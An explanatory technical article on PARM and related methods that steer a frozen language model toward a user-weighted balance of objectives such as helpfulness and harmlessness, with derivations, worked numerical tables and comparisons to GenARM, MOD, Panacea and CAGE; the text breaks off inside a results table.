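# PARM: a preference-aware autoregressive reward model for multi-objective test-time alignment

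## Steering a frozen language model with one reward model per objective

PARM (preference-aware autoregressive reward model) steers a language model toward a chosen balance of objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, without changing the model's own parameters. A second, often smaller model scores each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) as the text is generated, and the user sets the balance by giving each objective a weight. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) designed PARM to replace the separate scoring models that an earlier method, GenARM, needs for each objective.

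Objectives like these can conflict. In a talk on the method, Lin and colleagues give the example of a request for instructions on hacking a bank account. A helpful answer explains how, while a harmless one refuses, and a user might weight harmlessness at 0.7 and helpfulness at 0.3. Fine-tuning a model for each such mixture is expensive. They say in the talk that fine-tuning a single 65-billion-parameter model takes eight large GPUs. Test-time alignment avoids this expense by keeping the model (the base model from here on) frozen and steering it during generation.

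### Preference pairs and the closed form

Each preference pair in the training data consists of a prompt x, two responses, and a label for the one that a judge preferred. A reward model is trained on these labels to give each response y a numerical reward r(x, y). The labels are usually assumed to follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that response y₁ beats y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Because this probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, adding a quantity to r that depends only on the prompt doesn't change it. GenARM's theory relies on this fact.

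High reward is not the only aim, since a model that chases reward alone can drift into odd text. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the base model:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here π is the steered distribution over responses, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π departs from π_base, and β is the price of departing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) approaches the optimum by training. The optimum also has a closed form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made the basis of their own method:

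log π(y | x) = −log Z(x) + log π_base(y | x) + r(x, y)/β

The equation multiplies the base model's probability for each complete response by exp(r/β), then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues used it to fine-tune a model directly on preference pairs, a procedure known as DPO. Test-time alignment instead uses it to generate responses, keeping π_base frozen and taking r from a separate reward model. Z(x) is impractical to compute because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, so in practice a method has to build the response one token at a time.

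With several objectives, the weighted sum Σ α_i r_i replaces the single reward r. The preference vector α = (α₁, …, α_k) holds one non-negative weight per objective, and the weights add up to 1. No single setting is best for everyone, so researchers judge a method by the whole range of outcomes it can reach. One setting dominates another if it scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. If three settings score (6, 2), (4, 5) and (3, 4) on helpfulness and harmlessness, the second dominates the third, but neither of the first two dominates the other. A setting that no other setting dominates is Pareto optimal. These settings form the Pareto set, and their scores form the Pareto front.

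The reward models themselves still need training, and both GenARM and PARM keep this cheap with low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a weight matrix W₀ and learn only a correction BA, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and a rank of 8, the two thin matrices hold about 66,000 numbers against 16.8 million in the original. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. On GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues shrank the file saved for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB. (PARM adds a small matrix between B and A that depends on the preference vector.)

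### Scoring half-finished text

An ordinary reward model assigns one score to a complete response. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) instead applies such a model to unfinished text. At each step, it takes the base model's k most likely next tokens and appends each to the text so far. It then adds the weighted reward of the resulting text to the base model's score for that token.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model can fit preferences over full responses perfectly and still assign arbitrary values to partial ones, because training does not constrain those values. In their extreme case, the model returns zero for every partial response and the correct reward only at the last token. This model fits the training preferences perfectly, but it guides only the choice of the last token, so every earlier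 token comes from the unguided base model.

Trained networks seldom behave that badly. Khanov and colleagues report that ARGS raised average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding, so scores on partial responses carry some signal, although the same reward model both steered and graded the text. Another approach, used by Transfer-Q, is to complete the response for every candidate token and score the completed versions. This gives the reward model inputs closer to those it was built to score, but takes more time.

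### The autoregressive reward model

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, changed the form of the reward instead. Their autoregressive reward model (ARM) is itself a language model, π_r, and the reward of a response is the log probability that π_r assigns to it:

r(x, y) = log π_r(y | x) = Σ_t log π_r(token t | prompt, earlier tokens)

A language model produces its probabilities token by token, so the total reward splits into one term per token with no extra work. Training uses the same preference pairs as before and the loss

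−log σ( β_r log π_r(winner | x) − β_r log π_r(loser | x) ),

averaged over the data. Minimizing it pushes the winner's total above the loser's. No one labels individual tokens; the network has to work out for itself which tokens account for the verdicts. In one example from Xu and colleagues, an ARM trained for harmlessness gave high rewards to "respect" and "kind" and low ones to "ignore" and "cruel". (The version of this loss printed in the PARM paper carries a sign factor that, read literally, favors the loser. That looks like a slip, and GenARM's form is the one to use.)

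The constant β_r affects how strongly the ARM steers decoding. The loss fits β_r log π_r to the labels, but decoding uses log π_r without the β_r factor. An ARM trained with β_r = 0.05 and applied at β = 1 therefore acts like the fitted reward under a penalty of only 0.05.

Unlike DPO's loss, this one contains no base model. The same ARM can therefore steer different base models, including much larger ones, provided they share its token vocabulary. If s is the prompt plus the text so far and v a candidate token, GenARM samples from

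π(v | s) ∝ π_base(v | s) · π_r(v | s)^(1/β),

where ∝ means "after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1". Each token costs one pass through the base model and one through the ARM. For several objectives GenARM trains an ARM π_i on each objective's labels and multiplies them all in, with the preference vector in the exponents:

π(v | s) ∝ π_base(v | s) · Π_i π_i(v | s)^(α_i/β)

Take one step of the bank-account example with three candidate openings, β = 1, and weights of 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for harmlessness.

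| Token | Base model | Helpfulness ARM | Harmlessness ARM | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.108 | 0.39 |
| "Sorry" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.158 | 0.57 |
| "Well" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.04 |

For "Sure", the product is 0.6 × 0.7^0.3 × 0.1^0.7, or about 0.108. The base model alone would open with "Sure" twice as often as with "Sorry", but with guidance "Sorry" becomes the more likely opening. Swapping the two weights changes the probabilities to about (0.70, 0.27, 0.03) without retraining.

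### What the expressiveness theorem covers

Forcing a reward to be a log probability looks like a real restriction. Log probabilities are never positive, and their exponentials must add up to 1 over all responses. Xu and colleagues prove that nothing is lost. Take any reward r and define

r̂(x, y) = log [ exp r(x, y) / Σ_z exp r(x, z) ],

where z runs over all responses. The fraction is a probability distribution over responses, so r̂ has the required form. And r − r̂ equals log Σ_z exp r(x, z), which depends on the prompt alone. The two rewards therefore imply the same preferences, and in the closed form the difference disappears into Z(x), so they also lead to the same steered distribution. The log-probability version is unique, too: if two of them differed by a prompt-only term, summing the probabilities over all responses would force that term to zero.

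The proof is correct, but it concerns complete responses under the closed form. GenARM does not sample from the closed form. It rescales at every token, and the two procedures can disagree. Suppose a response has two tokens, first A or B, then C or D. The base model picks A or B with equal probability and then C nine times in ten. The ARM gives A 0.6 and B 0.4; after A it gives D 0.9, and after B it gives C 0.9. With β = 1:

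| Response | Base model | ARM | Closed form | Token-by-token rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A C | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.124 | 0.300 |
| A D | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.124 | 0.300 |
| B C | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.743 | 0.395 |
| B D | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.009 | 0.005 |

The closed form starts with A about 25% of the time, while GenARM's rule does so 60% of the time. The ARM gives A a high probability because A can lead to the excellent response A D. But the base model rarely follows A with D, and after A the two models put most of their probability on different tokens. This small overlap is evidence that A was a poor start, but GenARM's rule discards it by rescaling the probabilities at the second token to sum to 1.

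*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) gives the exact rule, which multiplies the base model's probability for a token by a value function, the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's completions of the response. When r is an ARM's reward, the value is the product of two factors. GenARM uses the first, which comes from the ARM's probabilities for the tokens so far, but drops the second, which is the expected product of its probabilities for the tokens still to come (each raised to 1/β). In the example, the dropped factor is 0.18 after A and 0.82 after B.

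Xu and colleagues point out that, under certain assumptions about how people choose, the ARM's token rewards can be read as advantages, which take later consequences into account. The theorem's construction supports this reading, since by the chain rule of probability π_r(v | s) is proportional to the sum of exp r over every possible completion after v. But that sum counts all completions equally, while the exact rule (at β = 1) weights each one by how likely the base model is to write it. An ARM trained without reference to any base model can serve many of them, but its rewards can't include those weights, which causes the error.

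GenARM takes its decoding rule, including this approximation, from earlier work on combining language models. One such paper, *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023), describes its per-token rescaling as an approximation to an intractable sum and likens it to a "temporally greedy" one. It is less clear how much the approximation matters for real text. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) reports an experiment that multiplied a model's probabilities under two different prompts and compared the token-level and whole-string versions on 200 completions. The completion "a great guy." scored high token by token, although the whole-string product made it improbable. GenARM combines a base model with an ARM instead of one model under two prompts, but the arithmetic is the same.

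Repairing the rule is also difficult. Calculating the exact value function usually takes too much computation, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that small errors in a learned substitute can compound over a long response. Rashid and colleagues instead train a reward model on partial responses, but their token rule also matches no single RLHF optimum.

### GenARM when PARM appeared

Despite its theoretical gap, GenARM worked well with a single objective. Xu and colleagues compared it with other methods on 300 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public set of dialogues with preference labels. Every method started from the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and GPT-4 judged the responses.

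| Comparison | Win (%) | Tie (%) | Loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM against DPO | 48.0 | 6.9 | 45.1 |
| GenARM against ARGS | 65.3 | 8.2 | 26.4 |
| GenARM against Transfer-Q | 66.2 | 5.9 | 27.9 |
| ARGS against DPO | 24.4 | 4.9 | 70.7 |

GenARM's margin over DPO is about nine prompts out of 300, which is only enough to conclude that it performs level with fine-tuning. Its lead over ARGS and Transfer-Q is far too large to be due to chance. Generating 128 tokens took 7.28 seconds with GenARM, 7.74 with ARGS and 130.53 with Transfer-Q, even though Transfer-Q looked only 20 tokens ahead to save time. GenARM therefore improves on ARGS mainly in quality, since it is only slightly faster. In a separate test with longer answers, ARGS produced gibberish at its usual reward weight of 1.5, and Xu and colleagues had to cut it to 0.4. One would expect this kind of failure when partial answers are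 scored unreliably.

A small ARM could also steer a large model, an approach called weak-to-strong guidance. Tests on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions, used the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 2, an open model family. Guidance from a 7-billion-parameter ARM closed more than 70% of the gap between this model and its DPO-trained counterpart when each model's answers were compared with those of the smallest Tulu 2 model. When they were compared with GPT-4's answers instead, it closed just over 60% of the gap with a correction for answer length and 50% without one.

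Lin and colleagues accept this as the state of the art but object to how it handles multiple objectives. Their first objection is that, with k objectives, every token needs a pass through k ARMs as well as the base model. The added computation depends on the models' sizes. If computation is roughly proportional to parameter count, adding a second 7-billion-parameter ARM increases the total by half when the base model has 7 billion parameters, but by only about a tenth when it has 65 billion.

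*PARM* also criticizes GenARM for training its ARMs separately, each on one objective's labels and "without awareness of each other". The ARMs' rewards may then conflict when decoding adds them up, and the text may not match the requested balance. *UniARM* (2026), a later paper in the same line of work, contrasts GenARM, which combines the outputs of trained ARMs, with PARM, which combines objectives within the parameters of a single ARM.

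The closed form gives no reason to expect separate training to hurt. A perfectly trained ARM differs from its objective's true reward only by a prompt-only term and a scale set by β_r. If the ARMs share the same β_r, their weighted sum is the right reward for every preference vector, and exact sampling would produce the balance the user asked for. Any harm must therefore come from imperfect training, ARMs on different scales, or the token-by-token rule. The rule can cause harm because GenARM drops a factor that becomes more uneven when the ARMs diverge later in a response. Joint training could plausibly help with the first two problems, but it does not remove the third, because PARM decodes with the same per-token rescaling.

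## How PARM conditions one reward model on preference weights

Joint training needs a single ARM whose rewards change with the preference vector α. An ARM can have billions of weights while α has only k numbers, so the practical problem is where to feed α into the network. Lin and colleagues insert it at the narrowest point of a low-rank correction, where a few dozen numbers can alter a matrix with millions of entries.

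### The adapter

Their adapter, PBLoRA (preference-aware bilinear low-rank adaptation), takes LoRA's correction BA and inserts a small square matrix between the two thin ones:

θ(α) = θ₀ + s · B W(α) A

For an m by n frozen matrix θ₀, B is m by r, W(α) is r by r, and A is r by n. The scaling factor s is fixed, and only W(α) depends on the user's preference weights. A compresses the layer's input to r numbers, W(α) mixes them, and B expands the result to the layer's output size.

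Lin and colleagues then divide the rank into r = r₁ + r₂ and set the parts of W that would connect the two blocks to zero. The correction becomes a sum of two terms:

B W(α) A = B₁W₁A₁ + B₂W₂(α)A₂

The first term is the same for every α and is meant to hold what the objectives have in common. The second holds the adjustments for a particular balance of objectives. A linear layer takes the k preference weights and outputs the r₂² entries of W₂. The training loss does not enforce this separation, and *UniARM* objects that shared and objective-specific features can become entangled.

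For an m by n matrix and k objectives, the adapter has (m + n)(r₁ + r₂) + r₁² + k·r₂² trainable parameters. With a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, r₁ = r₂ = 4 and two objectives, that is 65,584. GenARM would need two rank-8 LoRAs, with 131,072 parameters in total. Lin and colleagues adapt the query, key and value matrices in each attention layer, which makes 96 matrices in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-type model. PARM therefore trains about 6.3 million parameters and GenARM about 12.6 million. Each further objective adds 16 parameters per matrix to PARM and 65,536 to GenARM.

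### Training and decoding

Training keeps θ₀ frozen and repeats the following steps until the loss stops improving:

1. Draw a preference vector α.
2. Compute the ARM's weights θ(α).
3. For each objective i, draw a batch of preference pairs from its dataset D_i and compute the ARM loss ℓ on that batch.
4. Add up the losses, weighted by α.
5. Update A₁, A₂, B₁, B₂, W₁ and the linear layer by gradient descent.

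In one line, the procedure minimizes

E_α [ Σ_i α_i · ℓ(π_θ(α), D_i) ]

The preference vector is an input that sets the ARM's parameters, and it also weights each objective's loss. The ARM can lower its average loss only by changing its rewards as the preference vector changes.

The printed loss has a sign error because of how its label is defined. Lin and colleagues define z = 1 to mean that the first response is better, then multiply log π(y₁) − log π(y₂) by (−1)^z. With z = 1 the factor is −1, which reverses the preference. Their slides repeat the error. *UniARM* keeps the factor but defines z = 0 as "first response preferred", which makes the formula correct. The error is probably confined to the notation, since PARM's sample outputs change as the preference weights intend. When asked how to commit insurance fraud, the guided model lists methods if helpfulness has all the weight and refuses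 if harmlessness does.

For decoding, the user supplies α, and software computes θ(α) once. Each token then comes from

π(v | s) ∝ π_base(v | s) · π_θ(α)(v | s)^(1/β)

This is GenARM's single-objective rule with a different ARM for each α. The preference weights no longer appear as exponents because the ARM's parameters already depend on them. Lin and colleagues say that using one reward model instead of k contributes to k-times faster inference. That factor applies only to the reward-model computation, since both methods still run the base model for every token.

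### What the middle matrix adds

Lin and colleagues use a theorem to justify including W. Let b_i be the columns of B and a_j the rows of A, written as column vectors. If B and A both have rank r, the r² matrices b_i a_jᵀ are linearly independent. BWA is a weighted sum of all r² matrices, while BA is the sum of only the r matrices in which i = j. They conclude that BWA is "more expressive" than BA. In *ProSocialAlign*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) reuse PBLoRA for five objectives, including empathy and truthfulness, and repeat the claim.

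The theorem is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it, because the comparison holds B and A fixed, whereas LoRA trains them. For any single α, BWA can be regrouped as (BW)A. BW is an m-by-r matrix, so a LoRA that uses it in place of B gives the same correction. Setting W to the identity matrix turns BWA back into BA. Both forms can therefore produce every matrix of rank r or less, and no others. W might still make training easier, but the theorem does not show this.

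The extra dimensions could matter across preference vectors, since one B and one A then have to serve every α and only W₂ can move. A full 4-by-4 matrix has 16 entries to vary, against 4 for a diagonal one. The linear layer, however, gives up most of this freedom. Let M_i be the matrix it outputs when objective i has all the weight. Because the layer is linear,

W₂(α) = Σ_i α_i M_i

and substituting this into the formula for θ(α) gives

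θ(α) = Σ_i α_i θ_i, where θ_i = θ₀ + s(B₁W₁A₁ + B₂M_iA₂)

The parameters of every ARM that PARM can produce are a weighted average of the parameters of k endpoint ARMs. This would still hold if the layer had a bias term, because the preference weights sum to 1 and the bias could be absorbed into each M_i. The preference weights have k − 1 degrees of freedom, so the ARMs vary in at most k − 1 dimensions, regardless of the rank. With two objectives, they lie on a line segment.

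The full matrix gives a wider choice of endpoints than a diagonal one. Training also samples α between the endpoints, so it can find endpoints whose averages work well, while averages of separately trained models aren't guaranteed to. And because a network's outputs are not linear in its weights, moving along a straight line in weight space can still change behavior nonlinearly. Whether behavior changes in the right way has to be tested, because it can't be inferred from the number of entries in the matrix (r²).

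### The reward that joint training aims for

The effect of the weighted loss is easiest to see on one pair of responses. Suppose the labels call y₁ more helpful and y₂ more harmless, and the user's weights are 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness. Write m for the scaled margin β_r[log π(y₁) − log π(y₂)]. The weighted loss on this pair is

−0.7 log σ(m) − 0.3 log σ(−m)

Its derivative is σ(m) − 0.7, so the minimum is at m = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, where σ(m) = 0.7. Lin and colleagues use β_r = 0.01 in their two-objective experiments, so this margin corresponds to a log-probability difference of about 85 nats (a nat is a factor of e, about 2.7). Over 100 tokens, that averages to a factor of about 2.3 per token. Decoding at β = 1 applies the full difference, so with the ideal ARM, y₁ would be more likely than y₂ unless the base model's log probability for y₂ were more than 85 nats higher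 than for y₁.

GenARM has no such finite target on this pair. Its helpfulness ARM can always lower its loss by pushing the margin up, and its harmlessness ARM by pushing it down. The result depends on how far each ARM had moved when training stopped. If both margins are the same size, the weighted sum favors y₁, as it should. If the harmlessness margin is more than 7/3 times as large as the helpfulness margin, the sum favors y₂ despite the user's weights. Separate training allows this scale problem, and the joint loss removes it here.

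PARM learns to use α only from pairs whose labels conflict, because when both labels favor y₁, the weighted loss is −log σ(m) for every preference vector. Such conflicts appear to be common in this kind of data. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, scored responses from a model optimized for neither helpfulness nor harmlessness. On each of two dialogue datasets, reward models for the two objectives ordered only about 26% of response pairs the same way.

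Real judges disagree, and when labels are uncertain, the two methods have different targets even after perfect training. Let p_i be the probability that a judge of objective i prefers y₁. By the same derivative argument, PARM's loss is lowest when σ(m) = Σ α_i p_i, so PARM averages probabilities. Each of GenARM's ARMs instead fits its own margin, ln(p_i/(1 − p_i)), which is a difference in reward, and decoding averages these margins.

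| Chance that y₁ wins on helpfulness | Chance that y₁ wins on harmlessness | Weights | PARM's target margin | GenARM's target margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.7, 0.3 | −0.25 | 0.41 |

The methods agree on the winner in the first row, though not on the strength of the preference, and disagree on the winner in the second. There, judges nearly always find y₁ safer, and averaging rewards lets this strong preference outweigh a moderate preference for y₂ on helpfulness. Averaging probabilities limits how much any one objective can contribute.

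The closed form states the multi-objective problem with a weighted sum of rewards, so GenARM's target is the right one by that standard, though a user might reasonably want either. Both choices have precedents in fine-tuning. The loss in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) combines reward margins, while *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) explicitly averages the objectives' preference distributions.

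Averaged probabilities also may not correspond to any reward function. For example, on the first objective, response A might beat B with probability 0.9 and B might beat C with probability 0.9, so under the Bradley-Terry model A beats C with probability 0.988. On the second objective, every comparison might have probability 0.5. With equal weights, the averages are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.744, which correspond to reward margins of 0.85, 0.85 and 1.07. For any reward function, the third margin must equal the sum of the other two, or 1.69, so PARM's ARM cannot match all three averages and can only compromise among them.

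It is unclear how much of this difference remains in a trained model. When the margin m is zero, the gradient of PARM's loss with respect to m equals the weighted average of GenARM's gradients. The two targets separate only as the margins grow, and a short training run may stop well before reaching either.

### How much of the Pareto set training can reach

Lin and colleagues say that the minimizer of the weighted loss is Pareto optimal for each α, and that PARM therefore approximates the entire Pareto set. The first statement holds when every weight is positive, since any model that dominated the minimizer would have a lower weighted loss. (At a weight of zero, a minimizer may leave room for free improvement on the ignored objective.)

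A Pareto-optimal model doesn't always minimize a weighted loss. Suppose three models have losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on two objectives. None dominates another, so all three are Pareto optimal. The balanced model's weighted loss is always 0.6, but for any α one of the others scores 0.5 or less, so no choice of weights selects the balanced model. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) states the general limitation that weighted sums find only the convex part of a front.

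Hu, Xian and colleagues proved in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) that such gaps arise even in two-layer linear networks when the shared layer has fewer units than there are tasks. The solutions that weighted sums missed tended to be the balanced ones. With a wide enough shared layer, every task could reach its optimum at once, so the gaps disappeared.

For PARM too, network capacity probably determines whether weighted sums of the training losses can reach the whole Pareto front. The ARM loss is convex in the rewards, so if the network could represent every reward function, the front would be convex and weighted sums would reach all of it. Any non-convex regions must come from the limits of a low-rank correction to a frozen network, and their size is unknown.

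One possible remedy is to replace the sum of the weighted losses with a smoothed version of the largest one, as *Pareto Merging* (2024) does when training a related low-rank adapter for merging models. In the example above, with equal weights, the largest weighted loss is 0.3 for the balanced model and 0.5 for the others, so this rule selects the balanced model.

Banerjee and colleagues instead compute a gradient for each objective and, when two gradients oppose each other, remove the opposing component from each. This is a questionable fit for preference data. If a batch contained only the conflicting pair considered earlier, the two gradients would point in exactly opposite directions. Removing the opposing components would then delete both gradients, including the information about how α should move the margin. Real batches contain many pairs, so usually only some of this information would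 be lost.

PARM also has to solve the problem for every α with one set of parameters. *Panacea* (2024), an earlier method that conditions a fine-tuned language model on preference weights, provably recovers the entire Pareto front if the model has enough representational capacity for all preference vectors. For PARM to meet this condition, some average of the same k endpoints would have to match the best ARM for each α. One could check this directly by training a separate ARM for one fixed α and comparing it with PARM at that α, but Lin and colleagues do not report this comparison.

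The Pareto front in the theory consists of losses on labeled pairs, but users care about generated text, so even a perfect theoretical result would not guarantee good responses. Those responses also depend on the base model's own tendencies and the token-by-token rule. An ARM with the lowest possible loss on its pairs can still steer badly on a response that resembles none of them.

### Which preference vectors to train on

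The training algorithm draws α from the set of all valid preference vectors. Lin and colleagues do not name a distribution, but the draw is presumably uniform. A uniform draw gives the first objective more than 90% of the weight one time in 10 with two objectives, one in 100 with three, and one in 10,000 with five. It almost never gives an objective a weight of exactly zero, yet 30 of the 36 preference vectors in the three-objective test give at least one objective zero weight.

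Lee and colleagues show that the choice of distribution for the preference weights can matter a great deal. They train a language model by reinforcement learning with the weights written into the prompt, and draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution. One setting of this distribution is uniform over preference vectors, lower settings favor the extremes, and higher settings favor the center. Of three fixed settings, the center-heavy one did best on harmlessness against helpfulness but worst on humor against helpfulness, where the Pareto front collapsed.

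They also explain why an average over preferences can mislead. If a hard region of preferences comes up in 10% of draws, a model that loses one point there and gains one point everywhere else raises its average by 0.8. Training to maximize the average therefore favors this trade, even though it leaves users in the hard region worse off.

MAESTRO changes the distribution over preferences during training. In each round, it samples responses under the current distribution, estimates which preferences receive low weighted rewards, and shifts the distribution toward them before updating the model. On the BeaverTails dataset, with harmlessness and helpfulness as objectives, the worst-served preference had a weighted reward of 0.760, compared with 0.315 for Panacea, which also trains one model but uses a fixed distribution. This compares two whole systems, so the difference can't be attributed to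 the sampling alone. The comparison with fixed Dirichlet settings isolates the sampling's effect better. In that comparison, the benefit was modest when the objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness, and large when they were humor and helpfulness.

PARM was not among the baselines, and it differs from MAESTRO in ways that affect the lesson. PARM's weights are linear in α, so training only near the center would determine the average of the endpoints fairly well but the difference between them poorly. The model would then have to extrapolate to preferences near the extremes. This is a reason to sample the extremes often when training PARM, whatever the objectives.

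An adversary would also need a signal other than high loss, which would push it toward balanced preferences even if PARM already handled them perfectly. On a fully conflicting pair, the lowest achievable weighted loss is 0.69 at equal weights, 0.61 at (0.7, 0.3) and zero when one objective has all the weight. MAESTRO may have a similar bias, since a low weighted reward can reflect a hard trade-off as well as poor training. For PARM, the useful signal would be the gap between its loss at a given α and the loss of an ARM trained for that α alone. Measuring this gap requires training a separate ARM for each preference vector, which is impractical for more than a few.

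## Other multi-objective methods and other models named PARM

PARM applies the preference vector to the parameters of a reward model before generation starts. Other methods apply it to the parameters of the language model, or to the scores that several models give each candidate token. This choice determines how many models need training, how many must run for every token, and whether adding an objective requires retraining from scratch.

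### Averaging parameters or averaging scores

Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded Soups*, fine-tune a separate copy of the base model for each objective and then average the copies' parameters:

θ(α) = Σ_i α_i θ_i

A new preference vector only requires averaging the copies' parameters again with new weights, and generation runs a single model. Averaging works here because the copies all start from the same base model and fine-tuning changes their parameters only slightly, whereas averaging two arbitrary neural networks usually produces a useless one. Small parameter changes affect a network's output scores almost linearly, so the averaged model's token scores are close to the average of the copies' scores. The approximation gets worse as the copies' parameters become more different.

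PARM is a kind of rewarded soup of reward models because its ARMs are also weighted averages of k endpoints, but Lin and colleagues train the averages directly.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, also start from k tuned copies, but they combine the copies' output scores. Their method, MOD, samples each token from

π(v | s) ∝ Π_i π_i(v | s)^α_i

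where π_i is the copy tuned for objective i. The closed form explains why this should work. If each copy is the exact optimum for its own reward, it is proportional to π_base · exp(r_i/β). The preference weights sum to 1, so the product contains π_base exactly once and equals π_base · exp(Σ α_i r_i/β) after rescaling, which is the optimum for the weighted reward. This argument concerns complete responses. MOD applies it token by token, as GenARM does, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this may degrade the results.

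MOD is called training-free because it starts with k copies of the model that are already tuned. Tuning those copies still requires training, and generating each token requires a pass through all k of them. If the copies are LoRA adapters on one shared model, they take up little extra memory, but the computation still grows with k.

MOD-w2s, the weak-to-strong variant, fine-tunes k small models with DPO and uses them to steer a large frozen model, a setup nearly the same as GenARM's. However, DPO defines the reward as the log ratio of the tuned model's probability to the untuned model's, so exact guidance also requires a pass through the untuned small model. Counting only the k reward models leaves out this extra pass.

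### Conditioning one model on the preference vector

Conditional language policies (CLP), which Wang, Kidambi and colleagues introduced in 2024, use the preference weights when fine-tuning the base model. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), CLP injects the weights into the attention layers. Lin and colleagues count k + 1 trained models for CLP, probably one set of parameters for each of the k objectives plus a shared set. These are merged into one model for generation.

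Panacea, by Zhong and colleagues, trains a single model. Its adapter, SVD-LoRA, puts a diagonal matrix between LoRA's B and A, in the place that singular values occupy in a singular value decomposition. Some diagonal entries are ordinary learned numbers, and k others hold the preference weights, multiplied by a learned scale γ. Lin and colleagues point out that this is a special case of PBLoRA, with W₁ diagonal and W₂(α) = diag(γα₁, …, γα_k). The preference-dependent part of the correction is then

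B₂W₂(α)A₂ = γ Σ_i α_i b_i a_iᵀ

Each objective has one rank-one matrix b_i a_iᵀ, and the user's weight determines how strongly it counts.

PBLoRA is more expressive than SVD-LoRA in one way that the theorem about r² dimensions does not cover. With two objectives, moving from one extreme preference to the other changes an SVD-LoRA matrix by γ(b₁a₁ᵀ − b₂a₂ᵀ), which has rank 2 at most. The same move changes a PBLoRA matrix by s · B₂(M₁ − M₂)A₂, which can have rank 4 in Lin and colleagues' setup, and SVD-LoRA can't reproduce a rank-4 change.

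Lin and colleagues give the counts below for every method except Panacea.

| Method | What the preference weights combine | Base models trained | Reward models trained | Base models run | Reward models run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | Base model parameters | k | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| MOD | Output scores | k | 0 | k | 0 |
| CLP | Base model parameters | k + 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Panacea | Base model parameters | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
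| MOD-w2s | Output scores | 0 | k | 1 | k |
| GenARM | Output scores | 0 | k | 1 | k |
| PARM | Reward model parameters | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

PARM has the lowest counts among the methods that keep the base model frozen, but adding an objective to it is harder. Rewarded Soups, MOD, MOD-w2s and GenARM need one more model and can keep the old ones, whereas PARM's training has fitted A and B to the original objectives. It would be possible to freeze the rest of the adapter and train only the linear layer's parameters for the new objective, but a 7-billion-parameter ARM has just 1,536 of these. Retraining on the data for all the objectives is safer.

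### CAGE: objectives that bid for tokens

In *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that merging the objectives into one reward can hide the conflicts between them. Their method, CAGE, borrows an economic model in which several parties pay one agent to act in their interest. The objectives are the parties and the language model is the agent.

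At each step, objective j values a candidate token at w_j q_j. Here w_j is the user's weight, and q_j is the log ratio between the probability from that objective's ARM and the base model's probability. The objective offers a payment y_j for the token, between zero and its full value. The language model responds to the total payment Y:

π ∝ π_base · exp(Y/τ)

The constant τ plays the role of β. An objective's payoff is the expected value of the chosen token minus the expected payment, so offering less than full value can increase the payoff. A solver computes each objective's best offers given the others' offers, and repeats this until the offers converge. It considers only the 50 most likely tokens.

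Suppose the base model is evenly split between two tokens, τ = 1, and a single objective values the first at 4 and the second at 0. Offering y for the first token gives it probability σ(y) and gives the objective a payoff of σ(y)(4 − y). The payoff is highest at y ≈ 0.79, where the token's probability is 0.69. Offering the full value of 4 would raise the probability to 0.98.

Chen and colleagues prove that with k objectives the equilibrium maximizes

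Σ_v π(v)Q(v) − kτ · KL(π ‖ π_base) − kτ · max_v log(π_base(v)/π(v)), where Q = Σ_j w_j q_j

The last term penalizes pushing any candidate token far below its original probability. This theorem weakens their case against merging rewards, because the rewards enter the formula only through the weighted sum Q. Two sets of rewards with the same Q produce the same text, even if the objectives conflict in one set and agree in the other. CAGE differs from a plain weighted sum in its penalty for diverging from the base model.

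It nevertheless scored far better than PARM in their experiments. They retrained PARM from its official code and tested on 1,000 prompts, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the objectives. Hypervolume (HV) is the volume of objective space that a method's outcomes dominate, measured from a reference point. Mean inner product (MIP) is the inner product of the preference vector and the rewards obtained, averaged over preference vectors. Higher is better for both. CAGE+ is a variant that takes its rewards from the trained PARM model instead of separate ARMs.

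| Base model | Method | HV | MIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | MOD | 114.05 | 0.513 |
| Alpaca-7B | GenARM | 110.66 | 0.506 |
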